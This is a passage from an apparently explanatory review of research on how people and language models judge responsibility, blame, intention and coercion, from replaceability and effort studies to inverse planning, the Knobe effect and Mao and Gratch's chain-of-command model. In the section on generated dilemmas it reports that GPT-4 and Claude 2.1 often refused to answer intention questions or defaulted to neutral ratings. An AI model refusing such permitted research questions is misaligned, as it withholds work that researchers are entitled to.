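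Wu and Gerstenberg therefore varied how busy the replacements were. A helper with four busy replacements received an average rating of 69.5 out of 100, compared with 63.3 for one with four free replacements. The number of replacements cannot explain that difference. The model's correlation with the ratings was 0.91 in this experiment and 0.92 in a third, which also varied how busy the helper had been. Separate groups rated gears in a machine instead of craftspeople, and their ratings followed a similar pattern. Wu and Gerstenberg later explained in *Corrigendum to ‘If not me, then who?’* that they had not randomly assigned people to the craftspeople and gear groups, which weakens comparisons between the groups but not the results within each one.

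People seem to consider replacements, but the effects were small, and the researchers again chose the probabilities to fit the ratings. In the first two experiments, a model that ignores replacements and gives every helper equal responsibility was a better fit for about a third of the people who rated craftspeople. The ship always got built, so these experiments measured responsibility for success. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for blame but did not test it.

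If they are right, the chairman would deserve less blame when any other chairman would have approved the programme, although he would still be a but-for cause. The vice-president is probably even easier to replace. Wu and Gerstenberg suggest this may be why people hold those who make a decision more responsible than those who carry it out. Influence may be another reason. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) reports three experiments in which people assigned more responsibility to those who could influence others, and more still when the influencers knew they could.

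### Force, effort and possible effort

Language models can rate responsibility without anyone giving them a causal model. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) investigates what those ratings depend on, using a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant has a strength, the most force they can produce, and makes an effort, the fraction of that strength they use. Force is strength times effort. The pair succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

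The team compared the answers with seven simple cognitive models, each a different theory of what responsibility depends on. In this invented example, contestant A has strength 10 and uses 20% of it, contestant B has strength 4 and uses 50%, and the box weighs 5. Each produces a force of 2, for a total of 4, so they fail. The last two columns show the blame each model assigns, from 0 to 1.

| Cognitive model | Blame rises with | A | B |
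|---|---|---|---|
| Force | how little force the contestant produced | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Strength | how strong the contestant is | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Effort | how little of their strength they used | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Own counterfactual | the chance that trying harder would have lifted the box | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Partner's counterfactual | the chance that the partner's trying harder would not have lifted it | 0.48 | 0.11 |
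| Both counterfactuals | the average of own and partner's | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Ensemble | the average of effort and both counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.41 |

Each counterfactual number is the share of higher effort levels at which the pair would have succeeded. A could have made any effort from 21% to 100%, in steps of one point, and the pair would have succeeded if A had made an effort of at least 30%. That is 71 of 80 possibilities, or 0.89. B would have needed at least 75%, which is 26 of 50 possibilities, or 0.52. When the pair succeeds, the counterfactual models instead calculate whether less effort would have led to failure.

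Xiang and colleagues gave 55 such scenarios to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 as text and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how much blame or credit each contestant deserved. In every scenario, the two contestants were equal in strength, effort or force. The human ratings came from an earlier experiment with the same scenarios.

When two contestants produced the same force, the language models gave them about the same blame or credit, but people gave more blame to the stronger one, who had held back, and more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder. When the contestants made the same effort, people rated them about equally, while the language models gave more credit and less blame to whoever produced more force.

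Overall, the force model fitted all three language models' ratings best. Its correlations with them were 0.35 (GPT-4o-mini), 0.70 (GPT-4o) and 0.71 (GPT-4) for failures, and 0.80, 0.58 and 0.82 for successes. The ensemble model fitted people's ratings best, with correlations of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. None of the seven models compared with the ratings has any settings to tune, which makes the fits to people's ratings impressive, although researchers originally designed the ensemble model to explain this kind of human rating.

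Compared directly with people, the language models matched much better on credit for successes than on blame. Their credit ratings correlated with people's at 0.89, 0.79 and 0.90, but their blame ratings at only −0.11, 0.20 and 0.46. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people and the language models reach similar credit ratings through different computations. The evidence for this difference is weaker for credit than for blame, because on successes the model that averages both counterfactuals fitted GPT-4o better than the force model did (0.72 against 0.58) and came within 0.02 of the force model for the other two language models.

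A second experiment asked how much of a bonus each contestant should get. The contestants had not known about the bonus, so they could not have worked harder to earn it. The gap between people and the language models was clearer here. Of the seven models tested, the force model best fitted the answers of all three language models, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.95. The effort model fitted the human answers, which came from Xiang, Landy and colleagues' *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, almost perfectly, at 0.98 for failures and 0.97 for successes. People apparently consider what a contestant could have done when they assign responsibility, but look mainly at how hard the contestant tried when they award bonuses.

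Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues then extended the responsibility experiment to ten language models from three companies in *Actual or counterfactual?*. These are the correlations for the force and ensemble models:

| Language model | Force, failures | Ensemble, failures | Force, successes | Ensemble, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.38 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
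| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | −0.29 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.78 | −0.49 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Testing ten language models narrows the finding. For successes, the ensemble model fit the ratings of half of them at least as well as force did, so there is little sign of a special preference for force. The language models differ from people mostly in how they assign blame. For failures, force fit clearly better for seven of the ten, while force and ensemble fit about equally well for Qwen2.5-72B. The other two, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B, tended to blame contestants more for producing more force, perhaps because they treated the blame question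 like the credit question. Within each company's range, larger models generally came closer to human blame ratings, but force mostly remained the better explanation.

It is unclear why language models would neglect effort. Xiang and colleagues suggest that internet text may emphasise results, or that the models are worse at imagining how a failure could have become a success than the reverse. The models may also be able to work out how the outcome could have been different without treating that as relevant to blame. The experiments cannot tell these explanations apart. The models also had to answer with a single number, without reasoning step by step, and all ten are old by 2026 standards.

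### Rule-like answers about causes

Newer models do well on causal questions that don't involve blame. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on 11 questions about two independent causes of one effect. The stories were about the economy, the weather and society. They gave no probabilities, so there was no single correct number, and the researchers judged whether the answers were consistent with one another.

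Suppose a fire could have started from either a cigarette or faulty wiring. If investigators find that the wiring was faulty, the cigarette becomes a less likely cause, which is called explaining away. But if they don't yet know whether there was a fire, learning about the wiring should not change their beliefs about the cigarette. People explain away too little, and they let one cause affect their belief in the other even when they know nothing about the effect. Most of the language models showed strong explaining away and treated the causes as independent when the effect was unknown, as probability theory requires.

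Dettki and colleagues also fitted a small causal model to each set of answers:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁(1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 if that cause is present and 0 if not, m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and b is the chance that an unmentioned cause produces the effect. A perfectly rule-like reader has m₁ = m₂ = 1 and b = 0, so the effect always follows from a listed cause and never happens without one. Most of the language models came closer to this than people did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost matched it. People gave more weight to causes that the story did not mention.

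Asking models to reason step by step increased agreement with people among the models that had agreed least, with Spearman correlations reaching about 0.85. It also made many models' answers more consistent when the researchers added irrelevant text or replaced the names of the causes with random strings.

Avoiding human errors helps a model reason correctly about causes, but it could make the model agree less with people about blame. A reader who allows for a gust of wind or a third person may blame the smoker less than one who assumes the two listed causes are the only ones. Dettki and colleagues did not ask about blame, so this is only a conjecture.

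Language models also share at least one human bias about causes. *Causal Strength Judgments in Humans and Large Language Models* (Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues, 2024) found that 320 people and three older language models all rated a cause as stronger when it was the middle link in a chain than when it acted alone. Dettki and colleagues tested only stories with two causes and one effect, so their results may not carry over to chains, such as an order that passes from a chairman to a vice-president. Their prompts also did not specify whether to consider unmentioned causes, so people and language models may have answered differently only because they made different assumptions about this.

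## Inferring what the agent intended

Readers cannot see an agent's intentions, so they have to infer them from the agent's actions, and one action can serve very different goals. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley may want to save the people ahead of it or to kill whoever is on the other track. Inverse planning handles this by assuming that agents choose actions that suit their goals. A model first works out how likely each possible goal would have made the action, then uses Bayes' rule to reason back from the action to the goal:

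P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

P(goal) is the probability of the goal before anyone sees the action, and P(action) is the total probability of the action across all the goals. In an invented example, a trolley is heading for one person, and Hank throws a switch that sends it towards five people on a side track. A reader starts out 95% sure that Hank wants to save as many lives as possible and allows a 5% chance that he wants to kill the five.

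| Hank's goal | Probability before | Chance he throws the switch | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save lives | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.5 |
| Kill those on the side track | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.5 |

The probability of the murderous goal has risen from 5% to even odds. If the five people had been on the main track and the one on the side track, Hank would have had a 95% chance of throwing the switch with either goal, so the probability would have stayed at 5%. An action is evidence for a goal only to the extent that other goals would have made it less likely.

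### Separating aims from side effects

Knowing Hank's goal doesn't yet settle which results he intended. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, added a test for this to inverse planning. Their model represents the agent's choice as a decision diagram, which is like a structural causal model but also includes the agent's decisions and utilities, the numbers for how much the agent values each result. In the standard trolley case, with five people on the main track and one man on the side track, the diagram looks like this:

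- Hank throws the switch → the trolley takes the side track
- the trolley's route → whether it hits the five → whether they die → utility of 5 if they live
- the trolley's route → whether it hits the man → whether he dies → utility of −1 if he dies

Throwing the switch also has a small cost, so Hank does nothing unless he has a reason to act. Suppose the cost is 0.1. The model then takes three steps:

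1. It finds the best plan. Throwing the switch is worth 5 − 1 − 0.1 = 3.9 and doing nothing is worth 0, so Hank throws it.
2. It finds the best outcome he can foresee from that plan, weighing each outcome's value by its probability. Here the five live and the man dies.
3. It deletes parts of that outcome from the diagram and plans again. The intended parts are the smallest set whose deletion changes the plan.

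Without the man, throwing the switch is worth 4.9, so Hank would still throw it, and the man's death is therefore a side effect. Without the five, throwing it is worth −1.1, so Hank would not throw it, which means that he intends to save them.

In the "loop" version, the side track curves back to the main track, so the trolley will kill the five unless hitting the man stops it. If the model deletes the hit, nothing stops the trolley and Hank has no reason to throw the switch, so the model counts the hit as an intended means. The man's death is still a side effect, because Hank throws the switch even when the model deletes only the death.

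It seems odd that Hank could intend to hit a man with a trolley but not to kill him. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) shows that this conclusion depends on the variables in the diagram. If a single variable stands for both the hit and the death, then in the model the death stops the trolley, so Hank intends it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider this the right diagram for someone who can't imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. The story doesn't settle which diagram to use, and the same problem arose in deciding how to group voters in the causal models of responsibility.

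They also changed the test from deleting a result to asking whether some alternative would be at least as good for the agent if the result were going to happen anyway. The answer can depend on which alternative is considered. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job, because he would have earned the money either way.

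### Predicting what people find permissible

An observer doesn't know how Hank values the people on the tracks, so the 2015 model combines the deletion test with inverse planning. It starts with a 10% chance that he wants to kill as many people as possible. Otherwise, each track has a 5% chance of holding people he wants dead. There is also a 55% chance that he follows a norm of putting loved ones first, in which case his brother counts for as much as 30 strangers. A program draws many possible Hanks from these probabilities, works out what each would do, and keeps those who would have done what Hank did. The share of these who intended harm is the probability that Hank intended it.

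The model turns this probability into a prediction about permissibility, the share of people who would find the action morally permissible:

intention score = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (0.3 − P(harm intended))))

lives score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (lives saved − lives lost)))

permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

With the probabilities from the invented example, diverting the trolley from five people to one has a 5% chance of being malicious and results in four fewer deaths, so its predicted permissibility is 0.84. Diverting it from one person to five has a 50% chance of being malicious and results in four more deaths, so the prediction falls to 0.20.

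Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model against the judgments of 100 people recruited online. Each track held either Hank's brother or one, two or five strangers, in 11 combinations, and Hank always threw the switch. Participants answered yes or no to whether throwing it was permissible, whether he did it "in order to kill" those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to show whether they thought Hank valued all lives equally or only loved ones.

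In every combination, people were more likely to say that Hank acted to save than that he acted to kill. Their suspicion that he wanted to kill was strongest when the switch saved no more people than it killed, or when it sent the trolley towards his brother. When he saved his brother, they inferred that he put loved ones first, but they found his choice less permissible the more strangers he sacrificed. The model's predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.97, and a version with three adjustable settings instead of five reached 0.95.

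The fit is impressive for a model that predicts several kinds of judgement at once, though the team could adjust the model's settings to the data. But all 11 stories used the ordinary side track, where the harm is never a means of saving anyone. The experiment therefore tested how people infer motives from the number and identity of the victims, but hardly tested the distinction between means and side effects. For that distinction, the team relied on earlier evidence that people find throwing the switch less permissible on the loop than on the side track.

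The model also covers plans with more than one action. If Hank diverts a trolley from one person towards five, but can then throw a second switch that sends it onto an empty track, the model infers that he intends to throw both switches and save everyone. The team expected people to find throwing the first switch permissible for this reason, but left the experiment for later.

Researchers have to draw such diagrams by hand, so the model only works on stories that someone has already analysed. Recent work combines inverse planning with language models, as in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025). In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), a language model builds a model of a rational agent from a description.

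### Why the test fails for the chairman

Most people say the chairman harms the environment intentionally, but they don't say he helps it intentionally in the other version. With the environmental harm removed from his diagram, he still starts the programme because it still raises profits, so the harm counts as a side effect, and so does the help. The revised test gives the same answers, since he would also go ahead if the environment were going to suffer anyway. Inverse planning can't correct the prediction by inferring a hidden wish to do harm, because the chairman says he doesn't care either way.

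The wording of the questions may be part of the trouble. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked what Hank acted "in order to" do, while Knobe asked what the chairman did "intentionally". A model could correctly infer that the chairman did not aim to harm the environment and still fail to predict how people use the word "intentionally".

Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, offer a definition that covers both kinds of case: people think an agent did something intentionally to the extent that the agent's attitude towards it caused it to happen. The attitude can be positive, negative or neutral, but it has to cause the outcome by affecting the agent's decision. If a king's advisers read his wish for a bridge from a brain sensor and build one without asking him, his wish causes the bridge to be built, but he doesn't build it intentionally.

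The definition relies on how people judge causes. They imagine other ways events could have gone, favouring normal ones, and check whether changing the supposed cause changes the outcome. Most people expect a chairman to care about the environment, so they readily imagine one who does. Suppose a reader imagines ten chairmen, seven of whom care enough to reject a programme that harms it. In the harm version, only the three indifferent chairmen go ahead, so the outcome depends on the chairman's attitude. In the help version, all ten go ahead, so the attitude makes no difference. The chairman's indifference therefore causes the harm but not the help.

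Quillien and German gave each of 198 people either the harm or the help version and asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 9, that his not caring caused the outcome and that he brought it about intentionally. Agreement about causation averaged 7.23 for harm and 4.42 for help, and agreement about intention averaged 7.26 and 3.06. The definition predicts the gap in causal ratings, but that gap is clearly smaller than the one for intention, so it may explain only part of the Knobe effect. Everyone answered the causal question first, which could have influenced their second answer.

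A stronger test involved no moral wrongdoing. A two-member committee approves a professor's request for computers. Mr A almost always votes yes and Mr B almost always votes no, but this time both vote yes. If approval needs both votes, people should see Mr B's unusual support as the more important cause. If one vote is enough, they should see Mr A's usual support as more important. The 133 participants' judgements of intention followed this pattern. When both votes were necessary, they agreed more strongly that Mr B intentionally gave the professor the computers (5.67 out of 7, against 5.22 for Mr A). When one was enough, they agreed more strongly that Mr A did (5.39, against 4.83 for Mr B).

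The differences are only about half a point, and the researchers excluded about a third of the participants for failing check questions. Still, the reversal is hard to explain with any theory in which breaking a norm always makes an act seem more intentional.

The definition also deals with an old puzzle about accidents. Alice is driving to buy a gun to kill Bob when she accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be Bob. She was on the road because she wanted to kill him, yet people rated the killing only 2.76 out of 7 for intention, compared with 6.78 in a version where she recognised him and accelerated. They also rated her wish to kill him as much less of a cause of his death in the accident (3.48) than in the deliberate version (6.17).

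These parallels could instead mean that people judge intention first and then adjust their view of the cause. Quillien and German therefore tested a case in which the two judgements should differ. In a futuristic office, a brain chip turns on the air conditioning for employees who want the room cooler. When the chip responded to a request that employees made in their heads, average ratings for causation and intention were almost the same (5.22 and 5.26). When it simply detected what they wanted, causation averaged 4.64 but intention only 3.15. This supports the requirement that an attitude work through a decision, though it doesn't show which judgement people make first in ordinary cases.

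### Rival explanations

Other theories explain the chairman's case without making intention depend on cause. Quillien and German describe a later proposal by Knobe, in which people call a side effect intentional when the agent's attitude towards it passes a threshold that shifts with morality. People expect the chairman to oppose the harm, so indifference is enough to pass the threshold, but they expect him to welcome the help, so indifference there is not enough. In *What is the cognitive basis of the side-effect effect?*, Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) compared several explanations in a series of studies and found that shifts in this expected, or default, attitude fitted people's judgements best. When they changed the default attitude experimentally, judgements of intention changed as predicted.

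This is good evidence that people compare the chairman with what they expect of him. It doesn't clearly count against Quillien and German, whose account also starts from the attitude people consider normal. The committee experiment separates the theories better, because a shift in the threshold doesn't obviously explain why the number of votes required would reverse the effect.

Proft and colleagues also discuss the explanation that knowingly breaking a norm is enough to break it intentionally, whereas following one intentionally requires adapting one's behaviour to it. The chairman knowingly breaks a norm in the harm version but conforms to one by chance in the help version. Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo suggest that people learn more about someone's attitudes when that person breaks a norm. In the committee study, people found Mr B's vote more revealing than Mr A's whether approval needed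 one vote or two, so this inference cannot explain why their judgements of intention reversed.

Edouard Machery argues that morality isn't essential to whether people call a side effect intentional. People say that someone who pays an extra dollar for a larger drink pays it intentionally, although paying more wasn't the goal. In his view, people call a side effect intentional when it is a drawback that the agent accepts to get a benefit. Chandra Sripada explains these judgments by the attitudes that people attribute to an agent's "deep self". Rose, Livengood and colleagues (2012) dispute this explanation in *Deep trouble for the deep self*.

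Luck is a useful test because it can vary while the agent's aims stay the same. In an example from Quillien's *Luck and intentional action*, Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Only box eight contains poison, and it opens. People tend to say that she killed Bill intentionally but did not open box eight intentionally. If Joan knows where the poison is, the deletion test seems to count both as intended, since opening the box is her means of killing him. The causal account distinguishes them because Bill would have lived if Joan had not wanted him dead, as she would have left the lever alone. But she would still have pulled it if she had wanted to open box three instead, and box eight might still have opened.

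The main rival explanation is that people can do intentionally only what they know how to do. Quillien reports that judgements of intention follow judgements of cause more closely than they follow the other factors proposed to explain the effect of luck. But current causal models make no clear prediction about a poor marksman who kills his aunt with a wildly lucky shot, which most people call intentional. His unusual desire makes him seem more of a cause, while his luck makes him seem less of one.

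### Dilemmas built from causal templates

The examples so far are mostly handmade, and there are few of them. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, had GPT-4 write dilemmas in bulk for a benchmark called OffTheRails. Each scenario starts as a causal template with slots for an agent, an action, a good result and a harm. The template has three switches:

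- whether the harm is a means to the good result or a side effect
- whether the agent could avoid the harm or it would happen anyway
- whether the agent acts or fails to stop someone else

GPT-4 filled the slots, and a program joined the pieces into stories. GPT-4 couldn't reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both at once, so the team had it write them separately. The benchmark has 400 stories, made up of eight versions of each of 50 scenarios. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, but residents will temporarily lose access to it. In the unavoidable version, they would lose access anyway because of a city construction order. In the omission version, Noor lets a colleague do the renovation.

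One group of 80 people rated how good or bad the results were, to check that harms and benefits were of matching strength. Another 100 then judged 80 stories from ten scenarios with mild harms and benefits. They rated whether the action was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. These are the average differences in their ratings:

| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
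| Means minus side effect | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Act minus omission | +0.08 | +0.03 |

People judged harm to be less permissible, and more often intended, when it was a means to an end or when the agent could have avoided it. Fränken and colleagues had also predicted that people would judge acts more harshly than omissions, but people were, if anything, slightly more accepting of acts. The omission stories may explain this, since failing to stop a colleague differs from letting a natural process continue.

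GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated the same 80 stories. Like people, both gave lower permissibility and higher intention ratings when the harm was a means to an end or was avoidable, and neither clearly distinguished acts from omissions. On individual stories, the models agreed with people less about intention than about permissibility. They often refused to answer the intention question, defaulted to a neutral rating or gave the lowest one. Their judgements of intention and permissibility were also less closely connected than people's. The two models also agreed poorly with each other about intention (a correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.63 for permissibility).

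The stories may partly explain the small effect of making harm a means rather than a side effect. Noor's means version says that the renovation "requires" depriving residents of the park, causing inconvenience and disappointment. But she would still renovate if nobody were disappointed, so by the deletion test at least that part of the harm is a side effect in both versions. The means version also contains the phrase "As a means to", so a model could respond to those words without working out the causal structure.

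Later studies tested newer models on related dilemmas instead of repeating OffTheRails. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that models distinguish diverting a trolley from pushing a man in front of it, and cite intention and the wrongness of using a person. It did not compare the size of this difference with people's. *CORDA* (2026) gave models the same utilitarian instruction in four cases where sacrificing one person would save five: a switch, a push, a lifeboat and a transplant. Their choices still varied with how directly the action caused the death, as people's do. But the cases also differ in physical contact and in whether the death is a means of saving the five, so the variation can't be attributed to intention alone.

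*OMIT the Action* (2026) compared acts and omissions in a more controlled way, using mirrored versions of morally contested scenarios. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tested the Knobe effect more directly. It found little sign of the effect in models trained only to predict text, but a clear effect after fine-tuning, the further training that turns such models into assistants.

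## Inferring obligations, orders and coercion

The chairman gives the order, but the vice-president carries it out. How much blame the vice-president deserves depends partly on whether the order left any choice. The causal formulas and the deletion test don't distinguish an order from a suggestion, but Mao and Gratch built a model that does. They first used it in a military training system, in which a student plays a lieutenant and gives orders to virtual soldiers. When something goes wrong, the soldiers have to work out who is to blame from what they have seen and heard.

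### Plans and conversations as evidence

The model needs a plan, which its designers write by hand as a tree of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, and effects, which can be good or bad. It also has a performer, who carries it out, and an authority, who has to approve it. Someone can carry out a primitive action directly, whereas an abstract action breaks down into smaller ones. The performer has to do all the parts if there is only one way to break the action down, but can choose between the ways if there are several.

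The rest of the evidence comes from conversation. The model sorts what people say into six speech acts: informing, requesting, ordering, accepting, rejecting and counter-proposing (suggesting a different action). It assumes that speakers tell the truth, stay relevant and understand one another, so it isn't suited to a case in which a vice-president lies about the environmental report.

From this evidence, 43 if-then rules infer what each agent knew, wanted, intended and had an obligation to do. Each rule applies only if nothing else contradicts its conclusion. These are the main rules for conversation:

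| If | the model infers that |
|---|---|
| a speaker informs a hearer of something | both know it |
| a speaker orders an action | the speaker intends it, and the hearer has an obligation to do it |
| a superior requests an action | the superior wants it, and the hearer has an obligation to do it |
| the hearer rejects the action | the hearer does not intend it |
| the hearer counter-proposes | both know there is an alternative, and the hearer wants the alternative and does not intend the original action |
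| the speaker knows of an alternative but orders the original action | the speaker does not intend the alternative |
| the hearer accepts without any obligation, or wanted to do it anyway | the hearer intends it |

Coercion follows from a combination of these. If y has ordered x to do A, then:

obligation(x, A, y) ∧ accept(x, A) ∧ no sign that x intended A beforehand ⇒ coerce(y, x, A)

This rule is broader than Mao and Gratch's own definition, which counts an order as coercion only if the person is unwilling. Under the rule, a subordinate who obeys without protest also counts as coerced, because nothing shows that they wanted to do what they were told. An earlier objection is clearer evidence of coercion, but the model infers coercion with or without one.

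Forcing someone to act doesn't always force them into the result. Suppose the chairman orders the programme but lets the vice-president decide how to run it. The simple way raises profits and harms the environment, while the complex way only raises profits. The vice-president can't avoid the effects that both ways share:

{profit, harm} ∩ {profit} = {profit}

The model therefore infers that the chairman coerces the vice-president into raising profits, but not into harming the environment. If there were only one way to run the programme, the coercion would extend to all the programme's effects.

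Some effects depend on a further condition. For example, a shot kills only if the rifle has a live round in it. If the round is already loaded, an order to shoot also coerces the soldier into killing, but not if the soldier chose to load it. Someone who blocks every other way of carrying out an order is also a coercer, although the version of the program that Mao and Gratch tested omitted this rule.

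A coerced act can still be intentional. People who hand over their wallets at gunpoint intend to do so, in order to stay alive. The model therefore infers that anyone who acts under coercion intends the act, even if they didn't intend it before the order.

### Passing responsibility up the chain of command

To find out who is responsible for a bad outcome, the algorithm follows these steps:

1. Apply the rules to the conversation and then to the plan.
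2. Find the action that produced the outcome, and hold its performer responsible.
3. Check whether the authority over that action coerced the performer into the outcome. If so, move the responsibility to the authority.
4. Go up to the next action in the plan and check again, until there is no more coercion or no higher action.
5. Rate that person's responsibility as high if they intended the outcome, low if they did not, and medium if the evidence is unclear.

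The algorithm calculates blame by multiplying the degree of responsibility by how bad the outcome is. It also treats people who intended the outcome but failed to bring it about almost as if they had succeeded.

Mao and Gratch illustrate this with a real run of the training system. The lieutenant is on his way to support another unit when one of his vehicles injures a boy. He decides to split his troop and send half of it ahead. The virtual sergeant draws these conclusions as the conversation goes on:

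| What happens | What the sergeant infers |
|---|---|
| The lieutenant orders him to send two squads | The lieutenant intends this, and the sergeant has an obligation to do it |
| The sergeant warns that this will split the unit | Both know about this effect |
| He proposes sending one squad instead | Both know there is an alternative, and the sergeant does not intend to send two squads |
| The lieutenant repeats the order | The lieutenant does not intend to send one squad |
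| The sergeant accepts, noting that he advised against it | The lieutenant has coerced him to send two squads |
| He orders a squad leader, Lopez, to move the two squads | The sergeant intends this, and Lopez has an obligation to do it |
| Lopez says "Yes, sir" | The sergeant has coerced Lopez |

The remaining facts come from the plan, in which sending two squads splits the unit but sending one does not. The lieutenant knew this and chose two squads over one, so the model infers that he intended to split the unit. The plan also has only one way to send two squads, so neither the sergeant nor Lopez could obey without splitting the unit.

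The algorithm starts with Lopez, who moved the squads. The sergeant coerced Lopez, so responsibility moves up to the sergeant. The lieutenant coerced the sergeant, so it moves up again. Nobody coerced the lieutenant, so it stops with him. His responsibility is high because he intended the split.

The model's conclusion about Lopez rests on an order and a "Yes, sir", which is thin evidence of coercion because Lopez may have been glad to go. Its conclusion about the lieutenant's intention depends on how the designers wrote the plan. An officer who sends two squads may simply want to give the other unit more support, but in the plan both options have the same effect, support for the other unit. If the plan listed stronger support as a separate effect, the rule would show only that the lieutenant intended the stronger support, the split, or both.

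### Comparing the inferences with people's

Mao and Gratch's first experiment tested these intermediate inferences as well as the final blame. They wrote four versions of the chairman story:

- **No warning:** the vice-president proposes the programme and says that a report found no environmental harm. The chairman agrees.
- **Warning:** the vice-president says that the programme will harm the environment, and the chairman orders it anyway, as in Knobe's original.
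- **Objection:** the vice-president also suggests a harmless programme that would earn less, but the chairman insists on the harmful one.
- **Free choice:** there are two equally profitable ways to run the programme, and only the simple one does harm. The chairman says that either will do, and the vice-president picks the simple one.

In all four, the programme harms the environment. The 48 participants were computer science graduate students and staff at the University of Southern California. Twelve of them read all four stories and the others read two each, which gave 30 sets of answers per story. The questions about intention and coercion in the last three stories produced these results:

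| Story | Question | People who said yes (of 30) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Did the chairman intend to start the programme? | 30 | yes |
| Warning | Was it his intention to raise profits? | 30 | yes |
| Warning | Was it his intention to harm the environment? | 10 | no |
| Warning | Did he coerce the vice-president to start the programme? | 22 | yes |
| Objection | Did he coerce the vice-president to start the programme? | 29 | yes |
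| Objection | Did he coerce the vice-president to harm the environment? | 21 | yes |
| Free choice | Did he coerce the vice-president to raise profits? | 21 | yes |
| Free choice | Did he coerce the vice-president to choose the simple way? | 5 | no |
| Free choice | Did he coerce the vice-president to harm the environment? | 5 | no |

The model gave the majority answer to all 17 questions in the experiment. It matched 446 of the 510 individual answers (87%), the most that any fixed set of answers could have matched. Mao and Gratch also measured the model's agreement with each participant using kappa, adjusted for lopsided answers. The average was 0.732, which counts as substantial agreement on a common scale.

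This is a strong result, but the test favoured the model. Mao and Gratch wrote the stories to trigger particular rules and translated each line by hand into the model's terms, so the model never had to recognise the chairman's reply as an order. The experiment therefore shows that the rules produce sensible conclusions from facts that someone has already picked out, at least in four very similar stories.

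Participants also marked the lines of the story on which they had based each answer. Mao and Gratch compared these with the lines that the corresponding rule used and found an average accuracy of 0.85. Accuracy also counts the lines that both ignored, so it can be fairly high even when the person and the rule used different lines. In a six-line story, if a rule uses one line and a person marks only a different one, the other four lines still count as matches, for a score of 0.67. The rule that people don't intend side effects had the lowest accuracy, 0.70.

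In some of the mismatches, people made inferences that the model's rules lack. In the no-warning story, the model infers that the vice-president wants the programme because the vice-president asks for it. Many people also pointed to the line about profits, and explained in interviews that a vice-president would naturally want the company to make money. In the free-choice story, some people gave the same reason for denying that there was any coercion to raise profits.

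People also extended coercion from an act to its result less often than the model does. In the objection story, 29 people said the chairman coerced the vice-president to start the programme, but only 21 said he coerced the vice-president to harm the environment. In the model, the second conclusion follows automatically from the first, because the programme could not go ahead without the harm.

### "His intention" and "intentionally"

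In the model's own experiment, only a third of participants said that it was the chairman's intention to harm the environment, but large majorities in Knobe's experiment and its German replication said that he harmed it intentionally. Like the majority in its own experiment, the model does not count the harm as the chairman's intention, since it is a side effect of his plan to raise profits.

The wording may explain much of the gap. Mao and Gratch asked, "Is it the chairman's intention to harm the environment?" Like Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' phrase "in order to", this sounds like a question about his aim.

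The blame ratings fit this explanation. The chairman's average was 5.63 on a scale from 1 to 6. Even if all ten people who said the harm was his intention had given him a 6, the other 20 must have averaged more than 5.4. People who denied that harm was his intention evidently still blamed him almost fully. In the German study, which used the same range, people who denied that he harmed the environment intentionally gave him only 3.70.

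The studies also differed in other ways. Mao and Gratch's chairman says he only wants to make as much profit as he can, but he doesn't say that he doesn't care about the environment. The question about harm came straight after one about whether it was his intention to raise profits, which may have led people to contrast the two. The participants were also few and unrepresentative. Giving all readers the same story and asking each question to a random half of them would isolate the effect of the wording. Until that is done, the rule about side effects is best understood as a rule about aims, and it would give the wrong answer to Knobe's question.

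### The firing squad

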